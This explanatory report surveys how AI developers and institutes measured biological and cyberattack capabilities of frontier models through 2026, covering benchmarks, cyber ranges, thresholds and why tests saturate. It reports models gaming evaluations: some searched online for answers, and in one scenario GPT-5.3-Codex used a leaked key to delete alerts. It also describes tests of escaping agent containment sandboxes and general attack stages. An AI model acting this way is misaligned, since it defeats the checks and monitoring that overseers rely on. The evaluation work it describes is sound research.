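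Both the skills and the models have also changed since the trial. The participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti responded to this problem by proposing a new laboratory trial every six months, to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. He thought a lack of people who can run such studies was a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. He also thought researchers should start designing trials with expert participants, which are harder to run but closer to several of the worst threats.

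It is also unclear whether a trial like this overstates or understates the effect outside it. Active Site gave people a working laboratory and defined tasks, which a lone attacker would lack. But an attacker might be more determined than a volunteer and have longer than eight weeks. In March 2026, the commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) described the trial and another preprint from that February as the most rigorous attempts so far to base the debate on evidence. One trial in which nine people finished is still little evidence on which to base a decision about models several generations newer.

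### New thresholds and the latest Claude models

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced the ASL-4 biology threshold with CB-2, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having CB-1 ability, so the remaining question is whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to create a novel weapon. On 26 May, Anthropic revised CB-2 to "better track the threat model of concern", a change listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

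Weeks later, in June, Anthropic applied the revised threshold to Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is close to its earlier description of ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced states. A model can fit the ASL-4 description without reaching CB-2, because CB-2 is specifically about novel weapons.

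Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biological safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor abilities they would not find elsewhere. With a model this capable, much of the assurance that low test scores used to provide has to come from the safeguards.

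Anthropic still uses automated tests. For Mythos Preview, it had the model predict what biological sequences do and compared its results with those of leading US specialists in machine learning for biology. The model's average beat the 75th percentile of that group but did not consistently match the 90th. In May 2026, Anthropic added a task on designing RNA sequences. Comparing models with the best specialists, rather than the average one, leaves more room for scores to rise before the test saturates, but few people are skilled enough to set the baseline.

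In September, Anthropic again judged, with some uncertainty, that its latest model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of the model's human trial. Teams of experts had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

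These figures are estimates by people who saw the work, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, but they do suggest that the model saved experts a great deal of time. However, no model's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem. Experts had noticed much the same weakness nine months earlier in Opus 4.6, which presented good and bad ideas with similar confidence.

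Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He also doubted that this kind of trial would catch the decisive improvement in advance, because someone might find a way around the models' weaknesses between assessments. The first complaint is easier to fix, since Anthropic had set a threshold for the virology protocol trial. It later changed that threshold, but outsiders could see the change and argue about it.

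He disagreed with Anthropic about AI research. The company had decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for accelerating AI progress, which its policy sets at a doubling of the rate of progress. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. On 10 November, the day after the launch, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

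## Cybench and other hacking tests built to be harder

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no score on a hacking test can oblige the company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic still runs such tests, and in February 2026 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of them, including Cybench. Researchers at Stanford University released Cybench in August 2024, giving everyone access to a professional-level test. Until then, outsiders could run InterCode-CTF, but its challenges were for high-school students, and OpenAI kept its professional-level set private.

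### Difficulty measured by the clock

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. The researchers wrote a solution script for each task to prove that it could be solved. This check is useful because Palisade found an InterCode-CTF task with an outdated flag.

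OpenAI had sorted its challenges by an in-house expert's opinion of the skill each one needed. Zhang and colleagues instead used first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the contest took to capture the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They give every task a human reference point without the cost of recruiting experts. But each is the best result among many teams, so a typical professional would need much longer, and times from different contests are hard to compare.

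The researchers gave eight models one attempt at each task, with up to 15 actions per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5% and o1-preview 10%. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, although models solved 73% of the other tasks at least once.

Reasoning training gave o1-preview no advantage in this first round. It did come first on a version with partial credit, for which the researchers split each challenge into questions, such as which file contains the flaw. o1-preview answered 46.8% of these correctly but rarely combined the steps into a complete attack. The agent could see only its last three actions and their results, which may have held it back.

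Zhang and colleagues meant Cybench to "remain relevant for years to come". In December 2024, the US AI safety institute used Cybench's 40 tasks in the joint US and UK test of o1. The model solved 45% of them, and the best older model in the comparison solved 35%. The gap was only four tasks, but o1 solved every task that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. That pattern is better evidence of a real lead than the totals. The older model's 35% is twice the best score in the original paper, so the institute's scores can't be compared directly with the paper's.

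In the UK institute's half of the test, by contrast, o1 did worse than the best older model. The test had 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 solved 36% of those the institute calls apprentice level, while the older model solved 46%. This early version of o1 had trouble with tools, which could have lowered its score more in one institute's set-up than in the other's. Officials could have concluded that reasoning training had improved hacking ability or that it had not, depending on which institute's results they read.

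### From 17.5% to 100%

The table shows the share of Cybench tasks that models solved in a single attempt. Anthropic averaged the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 over many attempts. The last row comes from Section 3 of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

| Model | Year | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 12.5% |
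| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 93% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 100% |

The "near 100%" that Anthropic gave as evidence of saturation is the share of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved at least once in 30 attempts. That share reaches 100% well before the single-attempt score does. Opus 4.6's single-attempt score was still seven points below 100%, and Mythos Preview reached 100%.

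Anthropic also left out three of the 40 tasks for Opus 4.6 and five for Mythos Preview because of technical and time constraints. If Opus 4.6 had failed all three omitted tasks, its single-attempt score would have been 86%.

First solve times allow a rough estimate of how fast models improved. In 2024, the longest first solve time among tasks that models could solve was 11 minutes. If the 37 tasks given to Opus 4.6 included the hardest one, this limit had risen to almost 25 hours by February 2026. That is a 136-fold increase, or about seven doublings in 18 months. The models probably improved more slowly, because testers also gave the later ones more attempts and better tools.

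### Answers on the internet

Cybench takes its tasks from real contests, and competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests to reduce the risk that models had seen the solutions in training. Nearly half the tasks were newer than the training data of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all the other models' successes were on those tasks. That protection ended as models were trained on newer data. Opus 4.6 was trained on public web pages up to May 2025, so its training data may include solutions to any of the 40 tasks.

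An agent with internet access can also search for the answer online during the test. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination, to distinguish it from contamination of the training data. In late 2025 it used a language model to search the logs of its own past tests for cheating, and staff checked the cases the model found. GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks three times by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and o3 had done so once. The search found no such cases among nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o.

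CAISI had also made a mistake of its own by leaving the answer to one task in a configuration file, where the agents found it. Models often tried to guess flags from hints in the task description, but no guess was right.

Four cases are too few to explain much of the rise in scores. Each Cybench task is worth 2.5 points, so GPT-5's three cases could have added at most 7.5 points to its score, and probably less, because CAISI ran each task several times. But only the most capable models succeeded, and if that continues, cheating will raise scores most for the models whose scores matter most. CAISI warned that its search may have missed cases.

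Automatic marking has a related weakness. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. It flooded the server with data instead, and the marker counted this as a success. Flooding a server does some harm in the real world too, but it isn't evidence of whether the model could use the flaw.

### Why Anthropic called a 66% score saturated

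CyberGym is much larger than Cybench and closer to real work, with 1,507 tasks based on past flaws in 188 open-source software projects. The model gets a short description of a flaw and the code from before it was fixed, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. With one attempt at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 29.8%, Opus 4.5 scored 51.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Anthropic cited Opus 4.6's scores on CyberGym and Cybench as evidence that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber tests.

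The test was not saturated in any of the usual senses. A third of the tasks were still unsolved, and Anthropic gave no human baseline and had no cyber threshold. With so many tasks, chance could explain only about a three-point gap between two models, so the test could easily distinguish Opus 4.6 from its predecessor.

Anthropic explained that its staff had seen Opus 4.6 do things that the tests did not capture, including some that it had expected only from later models. CAISI's testers also used the model to discover previously unknown flaws in open and closed software. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce flaws that others have already found and described, so it cannot measure a model's ability to discover new ones. On this reading, the test no longer represented the danger, even though scores could still rise.

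That is a good reason to build different tests, but Anthropic went further and wrote that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". That claim was premature for CyberGym. Mythos Preview scored 83% in the spring, 16 points above Opus 4.6, so the test could still measure progress for at least one more generation. By 1 September, when Anthropic published the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, it had retired CyberGym "due to saturation" in favour of tests that require working attacks.

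Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a small security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym. But Google's agent called the model up to five times to produce each final answer, and the rival models' scores came from their own developers.

Saturated tests also misled people comparing the strongest models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview. This made the two models look similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

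Anthropic introduced faster detection of cyber misuse for Opus 4.6 without waiting for better tests, and said it might block malicious requests as they arrived. It had no formal threshold, so it relied on judgement and could have acted the same way if the model had scored lower.

### Google DeepMind's key skills benchmark

Google DeepMind (2025) began by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from 20 countries, and grouping them into seven typical kinds of attack. For each kind, it looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that normally cost an attacker the most and where AI could cut the cost significantly. Speeding up a stage that already costs little makes little difference to an attack, however well a model does it.

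Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Framework Report* describes how the company estimated these costs. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, with one or two specialists on each. The specialists estimated the cost of every phase, from initial research to the attacker's final goal, and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

The resulting key skills benchmark has 50 challenges that test four skills: gathering information about a target, building tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. An outside company helped write the challenges, which are new, so no published solutions exist for an agent to find. In the first results, from early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges but none of the 12 hardest.

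Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. This lenient standard suits a test meant to give early warning, but the scores are a poor measure of how reliably a model could carry out an attack.

A model reaches Google's Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Crossing a lower alert threshold leads to closer examination, and security experts decide whether the model has reached the critical level.

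| Model | Hard challenges solved (of 12) | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | not reached | not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | reached | not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, solved two of its 11 challenges using shortcuts that the designers had not foreseen. Experts read the logs, judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both as solved, which is the cautious choice.

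With only one hard challenge left unsolved, the benchmark could measure little further improvement in stronger models. Google had expected this and had already built a second version with the same outside company. The new version has 13 challenges, each a complete attack with several stages. For instance, an agent may have to study a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it and break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

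The second version let Google rule out danger again, but its confidence depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails a challenge ten times in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. After 200 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%. A score of zero also doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. A model that completes three of four stages gets the same score as one that fails at the first, so the next model could jump from zero to several successes with little warning.

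Google also simplified its testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests Google had used for an earlier Gemini model, including InterCode-CTF, an in-house set and professional challenges from the training site Hack the Box. By Gemini 3 Pro, Google had retired them all because they added little to the key skills results. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was again above the alert threshold and below the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Google had reached the same verdict since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the verdicts alone did not show most of the progress in between.

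### The UK institute's ladder

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models were completing apprentice tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert tasks in 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks within five attempts.

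GPT-5.5's score of 90.5% is hard to interpret because the model had five attempts at each task. Its single-attempt score could be anywhere from about 38%, if every task were equally hard for it and the attempts were independent, to 90.5%, if it solved the same tasks every time. Even the lower figure would be a large change from 2024, when o1 solved 36% of the apprentice tasks.

Either way, a later model has little room to improve on the five-attempt score, and there is no level above expert. The labels also describe only single tasks. A professional with ten years' experience can do many things that no short exercise tests, such as running an operation undetected for weeks. AISI and others therefore turned to cyber ranges, which test whole attacks.

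### How long the model may run

Evaluators limit how long an agent can work on a task, usually by capping its actions or its tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. Until late 2025 the limit rarely made much difference, because models got stuck early and extra time only cost money. AISI and the security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, found that newer models do benefit from higher limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow.

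AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private tasks. For long attempts, it gave them a tool that condenses earlier work to fit in the context window. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less.

Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

s = a + b · log₂(B)

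Here s is the success rate, B is the number of tokens allowed, a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

These budgets are more of a problem for testers than for attackers. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost AISI around $10. At 650 million, it would cost about $130 if costs rose in proportion, a small expense for a criminal group with one valuable target. But a tester making ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would pay $130,000 per model.

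With most models, the agent in the original Cybench paper could use at most about 120,000 tokens per attempt, roughly 1/400 of AISI's limit. A higher limit might not have helped the models of 2024 much, but a tester who kept the old limit for newer models would underestimate how close they were to saturating the test. A low score can therefore rule out a dangerous capability only if the model could use about as many tokens as a determined attacker would give it.

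AISI suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the token budget is small, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible one for estimating what an economical attacker would achieve. A state might care less about cost, so a test meant to rule out the worst case needs a larger budget.

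AISI's samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates. AISI also could not fully separate the effect of better models from that of better scaffolds. The trend may not hold outside hacking, since METR's results suggest that some software engineering tasks do not benefit in the same way.

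## Cyber ranges and attacks on real software as the newest tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver faces one vulnerable system and knows there is a way in. A cyber range is an emulated network of several machines. The model starts with access to one of them and a goal such as reaching sensitive data on another server. It has to explore the network, work out which weaknesses are useful and exploit them in the right order, so a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole attack.

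### OpenAI's first two ranges

OpenAI introduced its first two ranges in April 2025, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. One imitates the network of a small online shop, where the model must get through several systems to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. Each step uses a known kind of weakness, and OpenAI expected models to have some success with individual steps. The range is hard because the model does not know where the weaknesses are. The other range has only two machines and a short route between them. OpenAI conceded that it lacked realism, but included it as an easier test.

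OpenAI ran each range in three versions. In the first, the model got only the goal and a login key. In the second it also got a rough plan, and in the third it got part of the code for the solution. No model solved either range in the first two versions. With that code, o3 and o4-mini solved both ranges fairly reliably, while o1 and o3-mini solved only the smaller one. The older models did not always read the code properly.

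Giving a model graded levels of help shows how far it is from succeeding, and OpenAI also tracked milestones within each range. On the smaller range, o4-mini reached every milestone without help but failed at the final exploit. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of autonomous operations, but it expected models to improve and was already building harder tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November, solved both ranges.

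### From 53% to 93%

OpenAI kept adding scenarios. When GPT-5.2-Codex came out, VentureBeat reported that its combined pass rate was 72.7% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 81.8%, which correspond to eight and nine of 11 scenarios. In February 2026, OpenAI added four harder scenarios on skills such as avoiding detection. Neither model passed any of the four, so their scores fell to 53% and 60%.

A model passes a scenario if it completes it at least once in 16 attempts. On the enlarged set of 15 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%), GPT-5.4 passed 11 (73%) and GPT-5.5 passed 14 (93%). GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had different results on only one scenario, so the drop between them may be due to chance.

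With a rule this lenient, a 93% pass rate does not mean that GPT-5.5 could carry out these attacks reliably. OpenAI attributed the model's higher score to persistence. Only one scenario was left unsolved, so the range was also nearly saturated. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, three months later, no longer included it.

Some successes came from flaws in the range. In a scenario about avoiding detection, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed in a log, deleted the alerts and captured the flag. OpenAI called this method realistic but unintended. A human intruder might well do the same, although a real company's logs might not contain the key. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model tried similar tricks but failed the scenario.

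OpenAI also acknowledged that its range has no defenders who watch the network or try to throw the model out, and that its machines lack the clutter of a network people have used for years, which makes the right path easier to find. OpenAI published no human results, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether models beat experts.

### Ranges built by outsiders

AISI, the UK institute, has a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the range in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still rising at that limit.

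One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The published figures for GPT-5.5 vary accordingly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives three successes in ten, and OpenAI's July card gives two. In the same card, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the range in seven of ten attempts.

A rise this steep is less surprising than it looks, because a long attack multiplies small improvements. Suppose that every step has the same chance p of success and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then

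p³²

A model needs a per-step success rate p of about 93% to finish one attempt in ten, and about 99% to finish seven in ten. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, a modest gain in reliability can take a model from almost always failing a range to usually completing it, and this change is hard to predict from its earlier pass rate.

Counting completed steps gives more warning. AISI publishes the average number of steps each model completes for a given number of tokens. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* also describes breaking tasks into preset checkpoints and, when there are hundreds or thousands of runs to read, using automatic graders to find where agents get stuck.

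AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, was harder for the models. According to AISI, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both ranges, completing Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. This version did better than the one AISI had tested earlier, so a developer's safety case for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Another range, Doing Life, has 23 steps and antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts but never finished.

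Irregular also moved from single tasks to scenarios. According to its *A Frontier Fortnight*, from late 2025, tests that point a model at one weak spot had been standard a year earlier, but recent models were starting to saturate them. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, which requires choosing between branches, obeying constraints and recovering when the state of the network is not what the model expected.

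| Model | OpenAI's range (15 scenarios) | The Last Ones (10 attempts) | CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | CyScenarioBench, average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | not completed | none | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | not completed | 5 of 11 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 1 (later reports: 2 and 3) | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 7 | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | not reported | 9 of 10 | 59% |

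The results in the last two columns depend heavily on the measure used. GPT-5.5 solved 64% of the CyScenarioBench challenges at least once but succeeded in only 26% of its attempts. Astra, released in September 2026, solved nearly all of them at least once, though its average success rate could still rise. Seven months earlier, the score on this test had been zero.

AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already gained access and directed it to. The ranges do not show what would happen against a well-defended company, so AISI is adding active defences.

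### The first High rating

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. To turn this definition into tests, OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required the ability to find advanced flaws, run an attack from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to cause wide damage or avoid detection.

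OpenAI used a different test for each skill: professional capture-the-flag challenges for the first, the range for the second, and CVE-Bench for the third. CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 known flaws in real web applications, of which OpenAI ran 34. The model gets a general description of its task but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI's experts consider these tasks fairly easy. OpenAI uses them to check whether a model succeeds every time, so it averages three single attempts instead of counting only the best one.

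In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag challenges and scored higher on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%) and the cyber range (80% against 53%). OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, the skill that CVE-Bench measures. If that refers to the CVE-Bench score, the rating changed because of about three more successes in 102 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

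The range gives stronger evidence of a real improvement. In one scenario, a model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and use that knowledge to take over the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them key details of the program, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. In another scenario, it was the first model to reliably keep control of a target over an unstable connection.

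By contrast, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench in Irregular's testing. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but treated it as High anyway, as it had done in biology, because it could not rule the capability out. Failure on one difficult outside test was not enough to do so. OpenAI's next general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the same safeguards despite its lower score on the range.

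### Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A model could pass every scenario in OpenAI's range without doing either, so the Critical threshold requires different evidence.

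OpenAI's first test for this was VulnLMP. The model works for days on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and can pursue many lines of investigation at once. The test has no answer key because the aim is to find unknown flaws. OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead. Stronger evidence requires a reproducible finding and proof of its effect, and the checking system, not the model, must control that proof.

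GPT-5.5 found credible flaws and in some cases gained limited control over the program, but it produced no complete working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat better. It gained some control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 could use only to crash a program, but it also produced no complete attack. OpenAI found that the models searched widely enough but were poor at judging which leads were worth pursuing. It counted the results as evidence that both models were High rather than Critical.

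VulnLMP works well as a rule-out test while models fail it, but it does not give a score that can rise gradually. Two newer benchmarks give such a score. Both start from publicly known flaws, which makes success easier to check but also makes the task easier than finding new flaws.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the flawed source code, a short description and the later fix, but no working example of an attack. Graders verify up to 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score for a flaw is the share of these steps that the model achieves across five attempts, and the overall score is the average over all the flaws. In its September 2026 tests, OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of the five attempts ended in running any code the attacker chooses.

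ExploitGym is much larger, with 869 challenges covering ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. OpenAI says researchers at UC Berkeley created it with several AI companies. Each challenge comes with source code and an input that triggers a flaw in that code, and the model must turn the input into a working attack on a remote target. The model gets no credit for partial progress. It must recover a newly generated flag, which it cannot have memorized in training, and a second AI agent then checks that it used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut.

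In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym and a version specialised for security scored 39.5%, the highest score for a single model at the time, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. OpenAI nevertheless described exploitation in ExploitBench as the harder task, because more of the browser's defences are switched on. ExploitBench probably saturated first in part because its scoring gives credit for partial progress, counts the best of five attempts, and accepts exploits of flaws other than the intended one.

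### From High to Critical in two months

In July 2026, OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model failed VulnLMP. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, but it published no scores with the statement. It cited the views of experts, as well as internal evaluations from the previous few days that showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

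The evidence that Astra had reached Critical came mostly from two expert-led trials. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. In most AI-assisted security research, by contrast, a person points the model towards promising places and stops it from wasting time.

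Astra attacked a browser first. After 29 hours, it had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second trial, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours had used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

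Two hardened targets are not obviously "many", so OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet its definition. Irregular's results would have supported that argument. Its FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

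The two sets of results need not conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access and many hours on each of two chosen targets, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access across more than 200 challenges. One success is also better evidence about what a model can do than many failures. OpenAI made the cautious decision, delaying parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. At launch, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced security abilities.

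### The replacements fill up

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting, but memory of known flaws seems to have helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. ExploitBench gave full credit for this, whereas ExploitGym's second agent should reject such a solution. In response, OpenAI built a set of 20 newer flaws, which tests skill more cleanly. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

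By then, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag set because models had saturated them. It also replaced VulnLMP, which no model was known to have passed, with public benchmarks and the expert-led trials. One of the new benchmarks, SRE-Bench, was nearly saturated from the start. Its 262 programs, which models must analyse without the source code, were built from private software to avoid contamination.

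| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Sandbox Bench is an internal test of whether a model can break software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own agents. All but one of its 22 flaws were previously unknown. Models still score well below the maximum on this test and FrontierCyber, and they can't solve either by remembering published attacks. Both tests will be harder to maintain, because a flaw is no longer unknown once the software's owner learns about it and fixes it.

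Unreliable grading also limits these tests. The public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser engines, did not reliably identify whether a model had found the intended flaw. This capped scores for reasons unrelated to the models' ability, much like the mistakes in the biology tests' answer keys. OpenAI had another agent check each result and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

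### Measuring cost, time and realism

When every good model passes a test, evaluators can still measure how much each one costs to run and how quickly it succeeds. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He wants tests that use longer attacks in environments resembling real company systems, and that record the effort and cost. Slater sells AI-run security testing, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but AISI and Irregular have moved in the same direction.

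AISI suggests measuring the cost per success, which can still fall after a model succeeds every time, but only if attempts get cheaper. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular found that GPT-5.4 cost 2.7 times as much per success as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly three times as often, so an attempt cost about the same with either model and most of the saving came from fewer failures. Across all its tests, Irregular estimated that Astra's successes cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

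That assumption weakens the measure, because companies set their own prices and can change them at any time. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but tokens from different companies' models are not equivalent. Cost fits the definition of High well, since that threshold is about removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It fits Critical less well, because a single attack on a critical system could be catastrophic even if it were expensive.

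AISI estimates how long each of its single tasks would take a human expert. From this, it calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then beat the trend. But AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of those six. These models succeed too often for the calculation to work unless AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than an attacker could afford.

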